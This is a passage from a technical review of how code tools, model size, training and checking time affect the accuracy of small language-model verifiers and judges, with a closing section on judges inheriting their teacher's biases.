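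For numbers up to 1,000, $M^3$ is a billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with some estimates as high as 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a one-bit verdict on each of a billion claims would fill half of a 1-billion-parameter model.

A model could store the same information in far less space, though. Each pair of numbers has only one correct total, so a table of a million sums would be enough to check every claim. At about 11 bits per sum, this table would take up roughly half a percent of the model's capacity. A model that had learned to add column by column wouldn't need the table at all.

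The $M^3$ result uses a theorem that *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves for specially constructed tasks. In one of these tasks, each example is a string of bits from one of many groups. Strings in the same group share certain fixed bits, and their other bits are random. If the training data contain only one string from a group, the learner can't tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to memorize much of the string to be accurate.

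Brown and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the exact distribution of the data could ignore the examples and memorise nothing. With plenty of data, a far smaller model would also be enough for some of their tasks. The $M^3$ bound therefore applies to a verifier that stores sums as separate facts, not to one that has learned the rule for adding. The three-digit test measures how reliably small models do arithmetic, so it is better evidence that they need help with it.

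Facts such as birth dates don't follow from a rule, so a model without a tool has to store each one. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a limit by counting. In a simplified version, a model must recall $F$ facts, each with $v$ possible values. There are $v^F$ possible sets of facts, and the model needs a different setting of its parameters for each set. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ settings, so

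$$P \geq \frac{F \log_2 v}{b}.$$

A model that stores facts in its parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. A lookup tool removes this limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a language model with at most eight layers can retrieve facts about any number of people from a database, because it only has to copy the name into a query and the reply into its answer.

They then trained tiny models on invented biographies listing each person's birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. To recall at least 95% of the facts from memory, a model needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. The average fact carries 7.8 bits of information, so these models stored roughly one bit per parameter.

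Models that could query a database stopped needing to be larger once there were around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models memorised the database instead of learning to search it, and they did badly when given a new one. Having a tool during training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use it. A student trained to check a narrow set of facts might memorise those facts instead of learning to search.

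*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that better training can fit skills such as reasoning and tool use into fewer parameters, but can't shrink facts below their information content. If this is right, future small verifiers may learn to check sums reliably without a tool, but those that check factual claims will still need search for facts they can't store.

### What is it worth to reject more wrong answers?

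Kang and colleagues also calculate how a verifier's errors affect best-of-N. Let $p$ be the chance that the verifier rejects a wrong answer and $q$ the chance that it accepts a right one. The simplest case is a choice between two answers from a generator that is right half the time.

A quarter of the time both answers are right, so either choice is fine. Another quarter of the time both are wrong and no verifier can help. In the remaining half of cases, one answer is right and the other wrong. The verifier accepts only the right one with probability $pq$. If it accepts both or rejects both, the system has to pick at random. The chance of choosing correctly from a mixed pair is therefore

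$$pq + \frac{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}{2} = \frac{p+q}{2},$$

which makes the overall chance of choosing a right answer

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{p+q}{4}.$$

If $q$ is 0.9, raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts this chance from 62.5% to 70%.

The difference grows with the number of answers. Because this verifier also rejects some right answers, the limit on best-of-N with a yes-or-no verifier becomes $q/(q + 1 - p)$, which is 69% when $p$ is 0.6 and 90% when $p$ is 0.9.

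The same accuracies determine when a verifier should overrule a majority vote. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of $q/(1-p)$, which is 2.25 for the weaker verifier and 9 for the stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers with one vote are right 25% of the time and majority answers 70% of the time. Their odds are then 1 to 3 and 7 to 3, so a verifier must multiply the lone answer's odds by more than 7 to justify overruling the vote, and only the stronger one does.

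Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, use this criterion to predict when checking will help. They had small open models answer each problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker without tools read one solution for each distinct answer and could overrule the majority. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a majority vote, in percentage points. JEEBench is a set of difficult exam problems.

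| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model that wrote the solutions | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| A stronger model | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |

The small models approved their own solutions about ten times as often as the stronger checker did. Their size may not be the only cause, because they had no special training as verifiers and were judging their own work. The stronger checker also had an advantage because it had helped select the altered problems that made up part of the test. On the original problems alone, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

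### T1's results

Kang and colleagues tested T1 on MATH500, the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out, and on GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues introduced. With 64 solutions per problem and a 1-billion-parameter model, adding the tool raised accuracy as follows:

| Test | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, one comparison | 47.4% | 53.2% | 5.8 |
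| MATH500, another comparison | 45.4% | 50.6% | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 71.9% | 74.6% | 2.7 |

The larger gain on MATH500 amounts to 29 more problems solved. The gain on GSM8K is about half as large. One possible reason is that mistakes in word problems often come from misreading the story, as in Tim's case, and a correct calculation doesn't reveal them.

T1 beat an 8-billion-parameter model in two comparisons that tested different things. In one, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters used T1 to choose among many of its own solutions and outperformed a single answer from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. This shows that a small model can make up for its size with more computation. If the solutions are about equally long, writing 64 with the smaller model takes roughly eight times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, not counting the computation for checking.

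On these problems, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with a code interpreter chose better solutions than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without one.

Kang and colleagues also compared T1 with a student trained in the style of Themis, the earlier verifier that calls tools before it scores an answer. T1 performed better, possibly because of its design. A Themis-style student has to convert the tool's output into a score, so a small model can still misjudge a solution after a correct calculation. T1 removes any solution that fails the tool's test, regardless of how the learned verifier scores it.

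In the later version of the paper, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that T1, which uses the tool, improves verifiers that score steps and verifiers that write critiques.

### Token costs and lost answers

T1 has to generate a program for every solution it checks, while a scoring verifier generates no text. Suppose a solution takes 400 tokens and a program takes 200 (invented figures). Checking 64 solutions then adds 12,800 tokens to the 25,600 needed to write them. A system without the program check could use the same number of tokens to draw 96 solutions. But if its verifier accepts many wrong answers, the extra solutions may add little, because drawing more of them doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

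The filter also rejects some correct answers, because a program can contain a bug or test the wrong thing. T1 then discards a correct solution regardless of its score. In the best-of-2 example, suppose the tool raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.8. The chance of choosing a correct answer is then 67.5%, so the tool still helps, but the lower $q$ removes a third of its benefit. The loss is smaller with a large pool, where the limit falls only from 90% to 89%.

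That reasoning assumes the pool contains many right answers. On a very hard problem, perhaps one solution in 64 is right, and a faulty program can remove it. This may be why T1 lost accuracy on the hardest problems. It also did worse in geometry, where solutions often depend on relations between lines and angles that are difficult to express in a short program. With GenPRM's larger model, adding code similarly helped on grade-school problems but hurt on OlympiadBench. The theory assumes that the verifier uses its tool correctly, and this assumption seems to fail most often on problems where the main difficulty isn't calculation.

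### Are newer small models good enough without tools?

T1's students are small by current standards, so newer models with more parameters might not need the help. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested two recent models with 9 billion parameters on terminal tasks, in which a model configures systems, repairs software or processes data by typing commands. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task 32 times, and verifiers then chose the attempt most likely to have succeeded. On a set of 100 tasks, the chosen attempts passed at these rates:

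| Who chose the attempt | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model | 64.6% |
| A perfect verifier | 85.0% |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. This training raised the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt from 42.0% to 55.1%, but improved its score as a verifier by only 1.2 points. Tmax-9B learned to do the tasks rather than judge attempts at them, so training on critiques might have helped more.

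On one harder task, only one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts succeeded, yet as a verifier it rated 31 of them as successes. The verifiers could read the error messages and test output in the records, but they couldn't run their own tests on the finished system. Suvarna and colleagues leave letting verifiers run tests to future work, so it is still unclear how much of the gap between these small models and GLM-5.2 a tool would close.

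## How does a verifier's accuracy change with tools, size and checking time?

A verifier that runs code usually differs from one that doesn't in other ways too. Its developers may have trained it to use the tool, started from a larger model, or let it write more text for each check. To measure how much the tool itself affects accuracy, an experiment has to separate its effect from those of this training, model size, and computation per check. Few experiments separate all four, but several hold two or three of them fixed.

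### An untrained judge can do worse with a tool

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter before training it. Their main test, PPE Correctness, contains pairs of answers to questions from five collections. In the *pointwise* version, the judge rates each answer separately from 1 to 10. It gets a point for rating the better answer higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing scores 50%. In the *pairwise* version, the judge sees both answers and picks one.

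The interpreter lowered the pointwise score from 61.1 to 56.7. The whole drop came from IFEval, a collection of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Accuracy there fell from 57.4% to 34.0%, well below chance, while the average for the other four collections hardly changed. This is odd, because a program should be most useful for tasks like counting words. Broken code doesn't seem to explain the drop, since Xu and colleagues found syntax errors in only about 5% of cases and formatting errors in about 1%.

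Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google, did benefit from a code tool even without training as a judge. Its pointwise score on the same test rose from 61.9 to 67.1. But its pairwise score fell from 93.4 to 90.1 on RewardBench, a broader test that includes chat and safety. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to runs in which Gemini kept calling the tool and never finished.

### TIR-Judge: training a judge to use code

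Xu and colleagues then trained TIR-Judge (for "tool-integrated reasoning"), Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that judge answers with the interpreter. The training set has about 26,000 preference examples in mathematics, code, general reasoning, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. People labelled some of them. For others, open models wrote the answers, and a program compared them with a known solution or tested them against the stated requirements.

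The judge may run code up to three times per example, and the loss leaves out the interpreter's output. The reward for reinforcement learning has three parts. It checks that the verdict matches the label, that the output follows the required format, and that the code runs without errors and within the limit of three calls. The parts combine as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all three conditions hold,} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the verdict is right but another condition fails,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

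For safety and helpfulness prompts, the format condition also requires that the judge not use the tool. Xu and colleagues tried adding the three parts together instead, which lets a judge earn some reward for well-formatted output even when its verdict is wrong. With this change, the pairwise score of one 4-billion-parameter judge fell from 76.3 to 71.6.

TIR-Judge has two versions. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the training examples with a code tool, and the researchers kept about 10,000 trajectories that ended in the right verdict. They trained the student on these with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, it generated four trajectories for each prompt. The researchers kept one successful trajectory per prompt, preferring those with the fewest tool calls, and fine-tuned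 the original model on them before another round of reinforcement learning. They then repeated this cycle.

These are the pointwise scores on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | IFEval | Average of the other four collections | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, no tool | 55.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, with tool | 49.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 4B | 78.9 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
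| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 79.8 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no tool | 57.4 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with tool | 34.0 | 62.4 | 56.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 83.0 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 77.8 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

The distilled 8-billion-parameter judge scored 9.9 points higher than the untrained model without a tool, and 14.3 points higher than the untrained model with one. IFEval accounted for about half of the 9.9 points, and for nearly all of the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge's gain. The training set included over 3,000 instruction-following examples labelled by programmed checks similar to IFEval's, so IFEval is close to what the judges were trained on.

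One printed example shows what they learned. A user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of "o". Untrained Qwen3-8B counted by reading, found 23 in reply A and 20 in reply B, and judged that both failed. It then chose B for having more, despite its own counts. TIR-Judge-Zero wrote a short program that found 58 in A and 60 in B, identified lower-case letters in B, and chose A.

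The programs can also be wrong. In another example, the judge had to check that each item in a numbered list began with a capital letter. Its search pattern didn't allow for bold type, so it found none of the seven items and gave the reply the lowest possible score.

A tool can make up for a model's smaller size on some tasks. TIR-Judge-Zero, an 8-billion-parameter judge that can run code, has a pairwise score of 75.7 on PPE Correctness, and RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons only in text, has 75.3. The smaller judge leads by over 20 points on IFEval, one of the benchmark's five collections, where running code helps it count. It trails on the other four, averaging 74.5 to the larger judge's 79.0. Running code doesn't supply the knowledge that a larger model has, and the smaller judge trails most on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where it scores 58.5 to the larger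 judge's 68.4.

### The same training with and without the tool

The gains in the table combine the effects of tool access and training as a judge. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same data with code execution disabled. After one round of reinforcement learning, the judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but the other did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, another test of judges.

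The judge with the tool did slightly worse on chat and safety, perhaps because it learned less about them while it was learning to write code. Misleading program output probably wasn't the cause, because the reward already discouraged tool use on those prompts. This experiment is still the best evidence in the paper that the tool itself helps a trained judge, but it covers only one round of training, so the tool's contribution to the final judges may be different.

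### Did the undistilled judge have more training?

On PPE Correctness, the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero outscored the distilled version by 3.9 points in pointwise judging and 5.0 in pairwise judging. At 8 billion parameters, the distilled version scored 0.7 points higher in pointwise judging but 2.7 lower in pairwise judging. These results might suggest that the teacher's trajectories were useless or even harmful.

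But the two versions did not get equal training. On eight H100 GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero trained for 29 hours, including 23 hours of reinforcement learning. The distilled version trained for 11 hours, including 8.5 hours of reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues estimate that training cost about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill, including $130 for Gemini's trajectories. The comparison shows that a judge can learn to use code without a teacher if it gets more training. To test whether the trajectories help, Xu and colleagues would have to give the distilled judge the same amount of reinforcement learning as Zero.

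The effect of size is hard to isolate here as well. In the pairwise test, the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter one, 76.3 to 75.7. The smaller judge started from a later release of Qwen3, so improvements in the base model may have offset its smaller size.

### AgentV-RL: checking a solution in both directions

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for mathematics that uses more computation to check each solution. It examines every solution twice. In the *forward* check, it starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. In the *backward* check, it starts from the final answer and works out what would have to be true for that answer to be right. Each check begins with a plan, then goes through the planned steps one at a time, running up to three Python programs, and ends with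 "true" or "false". The solution's score is the probability of "true", averaged over the two checks.

In one of the paper's examples of the backward check, the task is to find $a + b$, given that multiplying $4t^2 + bt - 2$ by $3t^2 + 5t + a$ produces a known polynomial whose $t^3$ term is $26t^3$. The solution being checked has $a = -3$ and $b = 11/2$. The verifier runs a program to expand the product and finds that the coefficient of $t^3$ is $3b + 20$, which must equal 26. With $b = 11/2$ it would be 36.5, so the answer is wrong.

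To make the training data, the team sampled eight solutions to each problem and dropped problems that the generator always or never solved. A language model then played the forward or the backward role and wrote a trajectory for each solution. The team kept trajectories whose verdict matched the known answer, and fine-tuned a single Qwen3-4B model for both roles on about 15,000 of them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. As with TIR-Judge, the loss left out the interpreter's output.

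### A 25-point lead over a weak baseline

Zhang, Fu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter verifier beats the best outcome reward models by up to 25.2 points. The figure comes from best-of-N on MATH500 with 128 solutions per problem, all written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the results at that number of solutions, in percent:

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
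|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (8B), scores whole solutions | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM (70B), scores whole solutions | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores steps | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, writes one critique | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL (4B) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The 25.2-point lead is over Skywork-V2. The lead over INF-ORM, the strongest outcome reward model on MATH500, is 23.6 points. Both models learned from preferences between answers, and neither is very good at this task. The generator's first attempts were right about 47% of the time, and using Skywork-V2 to choose among 128 solutions added only about 7 points.

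A more informative comparison is with Qwen3-4B, the model that AgentV-RL started from, which already scored 72.4% before this training. The whole method therefore added 6.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat AgentV-RL on GSM8K by 2.1 points without writing any text. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, AgentV-RL led that model by two of 30 problems. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also leave out majority voting, which did better than plain best-of-N in Montgomery and colleagues' tests.

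The base model matters more here than the number of parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this method raised its score on MATH500 from 45.2% to 60.6%, but it still scored almost 12 points lower than the untrained Qwen model, which is half its size.

### How much came from the tool?

An appendix to the AgentV-RL paper compares the verifier with and without Python:

| Test and number of solutions | Base model | Without Python | With Python |
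|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 32 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| MATH500, 64 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| MATH500, 128 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Gaokao2023, 32 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| Gaokao2023, 64 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Gaokao2023, 128 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

On MATH500 with 128 solutions per problem, 5.0 of the 6.6 points gained came without Python. Python added the other 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. It accounted for a larger share of the gain on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, and for all of it with 32 solutions per problem. GenPRM had also gained more from written analysis than from running code.

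The paper does not make clear whether the version without Python was trained separately or only lost access to the interpreter. If it only lost access, the comparison would overstate the tool's value, because the verifier would have learned to rely on programs it could no longer run.

In the tool's records, the verifier ran an average of 1.60 programs when its verdict was right and 1.34 when it was wrong. This is weaker evidence that running more programs improves verdicts, because the solutions that were easy to test with a program may have been easier to judge anyway.

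Zhang, Fu and colleagues also measured how often verifiers judged answers correctly outside mathematics. On 150 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, AgentV-RL with web search was right 66% of the time and Qwen3-4B 40%. Mistral-Small, a text-only judge with 24 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. A three-point difference is small on a test of this size, so the small verifier with search did about as well as the much larger one without it.

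### The cost of a longer check

Zhang, Fu and colleagues measured the cost of each check on one A100 graphics processor, with 128 checks running at once:

| Method | Tokens | Python calls | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one critique | 2,560 | 0 | 119 |
| Forward check only | 4,114 | 0.9 | 159 |
| Backward check only | 4,235 | 0.7 | 164 |
| Both checks | 8,349 | 1.6 | 323 |

The full method writes over three times as many tokens as the base model and takes 2.7 times as long. Checking 128 solutions to one problem takes about 1.07 million tokens. Each of its two checks was also competitive in best-of-N when used alone, so a developer with a small budget could run only one, halving the compute and keeping much of the benefit.

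So the 6.6-point gain over the base model wasn't measured at equal computation. With the computation used for one full AgentV-RL check, Qwen3-4B could write three critiques of a solution and average their scores. Averaging over several trajectories per solution improved AgentV-RL, as averaging over several critiques improved ThinkPRM. Some of AgentV-RL's lead may therefore come from checking more than once. The paper doesn't include the experiment that would settle this, in which the base model writes three critiques per solution.

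Running the programs takes very little time, about 49 milliseconds each in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026). Most of the extra computation comes from the text the verifier writes before and after each call. Outside mathematics, *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for models that check citations, estimates that letting a model look up references makes each check 2.2 to 4.4 times as expensive, with no proportional gain in accuracy.

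A verifier with a tool doesn't have to be slow, though. Xu and colleagues favoured training examples with few tool calls and short reasoning, so TIR-Judge handled more prompts per second than the text-only judges they compared it with. Those judges write long chains of reasoning, and TIR-Judge's tool may have replaced some of the reasoning it would otherwise have written.

### Is training worth more than size?

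Some of the clearest evidence comes from *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested verifiers, called judges, on the work of agents that operate computer programs by clicking and typing. A judge receives the agent's actions and the last screenshots, but these may not show whether a file was saved correctly, so the judge can send requests to a second model, the *probe*, which inspects the live system. Every judge had the same prompts and a limit of two requests, and the same probe on a given test, so the judges differed only in size and training.

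The trained judges first imitated trajectories from Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, and then went through reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for a right verdict reached without the probe. A wrong verdict cost more if the judge hadn't used the probe at all. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the tasks' own automatic tests, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks:

| Judge | Prompted only | Trained |
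|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V (1B) | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 62.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 69.6% | not trained |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | not trained |

Training added 21 points to the smallest judge's score and 4.5 to the 4-billion-parameter judge's. Even the 1-billion-parameter judge then outscored its teacher and GPT-5.4. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that choosing the right checks and stopping at the right time matter more than size. In one example, the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 had the probe compare all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge had it look for one slide without notes.

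However, the averages hide the benefit of a stronger model on desktop tasks, where GPT-5.4 agreed with the tests 81.9% of the time and the untrained 4-billion-parameter judge 73.7%. The small judge did better on mobile tasks, with 73.5% against 64.0% for GPT-5.4, so the two differences roughly cancel out. After training on desktop tasks alone, the small judge matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop at 82.0%. The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 in the average comes from the mobile and web tests, which have 100 recorded attempts each.

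The trained 4-billion-parameter judge also used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. This count excludes the text the judges wrote.

Liao and colleagues varied size and tool access together, using verifiers with no special training. They had a small generator practise on competition problems without knowing the answers. The generator earned a reward for matching the answer with the most votes among its attempts, and attempts that the verifier approved got extra votes. With no verifier, the generator reached 15.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With one, it reached these scores:

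| Verifier | Without running code | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.0% | 21.7% |

The tool added 2.5 points for the small verifier and 1.7 for the large one. The small verifier with code did slightly better than the large one without it, much as T1's 1-billion-parameter verifier beat an 8-billion-parameter one. But the test has only 30 problems, so even the larger gain is less than one problem on average, and scores varied between runs by a similar amount. The figures also measure the generator after training, so they test the verifier only indirectly.

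Tools seem to stop helping verifiers below a certain size. A 500-million-parameter verifier tested by Liao and colleagues wrote such unreliable programs that the weighted vote became less stable than an ordinary majority vote.

### Tasks where tools do not help

Most of these experiments use problems that suit a tool. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of problems. Its system adds tools to existing judges without training the judges. A language model decides whether web search, code execution or a mathematical check would help to assess an answer. If none seems useful, the existing judge evaluates the answer without tools.

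Tools helped most with difficult programming problems. With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% of the time with them. The 38% is worse than guessing, possibly because the incorrect programs came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o was biased toward their style.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging long factual answers was 63% without tools and 81% with them. With a detailed prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without tools and 80% with them. The detailed prompt alone therefore provided most of the gain that web search did, at a much lower cost.

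Tools gave mixed results in mathematics. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version that used them. On a larger set of mathematical comparisons, tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%.

On simple programming tasks, adding code execution lowered the agreement of judges based on GPT-4 models with the labels by up to 9 points. These judges already chose correctly more than 97% of the time without the tool, so it had few mistakes to fix and could overturn many correct verdicts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code tool added noise.

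On chat and safety prompts, the system didn't use its tools 74% of the time and lost less than 2 points overall. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the mistakes it made when using a tool. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the one that refused. In 18 of the 30, including six of those nine, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

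The instructions around the tools also mattered. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without their system for choosing and using them, the model did no better on any of four datasets. With the detailed prompt, it also gave more verdicts that a program couldn't read. This fits what Xu and colleagues saw in the untrained Qwen models.

Training in tool use doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Themis did very well on its own test but scored between 48.0% and 49.5% on the datasets that Findeis and colleagues tried, no better than guessing. They acknowledge that their setup may have caused the low scores. Themis's code tool also needs ready-made tests for each program, which these datasets don't supply.

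### Do the results form a scaling law?

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size or the computation used to train it. A common form has the error fall as a power of the size:

$$E = a P^{-b},$$

where $E$ is the error, $P$ is the number of parameters, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from experiments. With two unknown constants, the curve will pass exactly through almost any two results, so it takes at least a third to test it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) shows what a serious test involves. The paper fits three formulas for how often models solve problems, checks whether the estimated constants stay stable as computation grows by factors of ten, and predicts the most expensive model's performance from cheaper ones.

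The results for verifiers with tools don't cleanly isolate the effect of size. TIR-Judge's two sizes come from different releases of Qwen3. VeriCUA's three small judges come from two model families, and after training the 1-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 2-billion-parameter one.

AgentV-RL offers the most promising comparison of sizes because its three models come from one family. On MATH500 with 128 solutions, accuracy was 62.2% at 0.6 billion parameters, 68.0% at 1.7 billion and 79.0% at 4 billion. Zhang, Fu and colleagues present these as results without training, but the figures for the largest model are identical to those of their trained verifier. If the two smaller models were untrained, the gain from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters combines the effects of size and training. A straight line through the first two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, would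 predict about 73% at 4 billion. Training might then account for the other 6 points, though two results are a poor basis for a prediction.

A formula for a verifier's accuracy would also need to account for the generator whose answers it checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that as generators get stronger, verifiers catch a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accept only a slightly larger share of their right ones. The same verifier, with the same tools and checking time, would therefore look less accurate when paired with a stronger generator.

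## Which biases does the student take over from its teacher?

One verifier may occasionally misjudge answers of every kind, while another with the same accuracy approves one particular kind of wrong answer nearly every time. A student can learn both kinds of mistake from its teacher's critiques, but only the occasional, scattered ones fade as the training data grows.

More training data makes a student less likely to learn its teacher's random errors, but more likely to learn a consistent bias. If a teacher mislabels 20% of answers at random, the chance that most labels are wrong is about 1% for 11 answers of some type and practically zero for 101. If the teacher is instead biased toward long answers, and so picks the wrong one in 60% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, the chance that most labels are wrong is 75% for 11 such pairs and 98% for 101.

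Averaging over several judges has the same limit. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the variance of the average error of $k$ judges as

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' errors. More judges shrink the second term but leave $\rho$ untouched. If the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, the panel removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Its random errors do average out, so its verdicts become more consistent while staying almost as biased.

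### A preference for the teacher's own answers

Language models often rate their own answers too highly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a student also learns to favour its teacher's answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on pairs of answers with labels and feedback from GPT-4, and another copy on the same pairs with labels and feedback from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 had written some of the answers, so it was often judging its own.

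The main test used pairs of answers from OffsetBias. GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in every pair, having been told to go off topic or include factual errors, and other models wrote the better ones. GPT-4's student picked the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's student and 32.2% for the untrained model. All three scored below chance, probably because GPT-4 made the flawed answers look good, so the low scores alone don't show a bias towards GPT-4. The difference between the two students is better evidence. On ordinary tests with human labels, GPT-4's student was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so a developer who relied only on those tests would have chosen the more biased judge.

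The student may have learned to prefer a certain kind of answer rather than GPT-4's answers as such. In examples from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's feedback praises citations, informativeness and depth, which are typical of its own answers. The student also rewarded vividness and depth, and overlooked that an answer was off topic.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the feedback alone carries the bias by retraining both students on only the pairs where the two teachers had chosen the same answer. A gap of 5.0 points remained between the students on OffsetBias, down from 8.7, so the reasons were biased even when the labels matched. With a second training set, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3, which makes the contribution of the labels less clear. A filter that checks only verdicts would miss this bias, as it misses wrong reasons.

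### AGDe-Judge: filtering labels and rewriting feedback

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds an *assistant*, a cheaper model that doesn't share GPT-4's preference for its own answers. They tried GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this role. The method has three stages:

1. **Filter the labels.** The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. The researchers take 1,000 pairs on which the two agree and use direct preference optimization to train a Llama 2 model to favour the chosen answers. They then compute a margin for every pair and drop pairs with a small one.
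2. **Rewrite the feedback.** The assistant lists severe flaws in both answers, then revises the teacher's feedback to take account of them.
3. **Fine-tune the student** on the remaining labels and the new feedback.

For a question $x$ with a labelled better answer $y^+$ and worse answer $y^-$, the margin is

$$t = \log\frac{M(y^+ \mid x)}{M_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{M(y^- \mid x)}{M_0(y^- \mid x)},$$

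where $M$ is the Llama model after this training and $M_0$ is the same model before it. The margin is large if learning from the agreed labels made the supposedly better answer much more likely relative to the other one. Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 5.

The table shows how often each student picked the better answer on OffsetBias and on Arena-Human, a set of comparisons by visitors to a public website.

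| Source of the training data | OffsetBias | Arena-Human |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixed | 19.4% | 59.8% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.1% | 59.8% |
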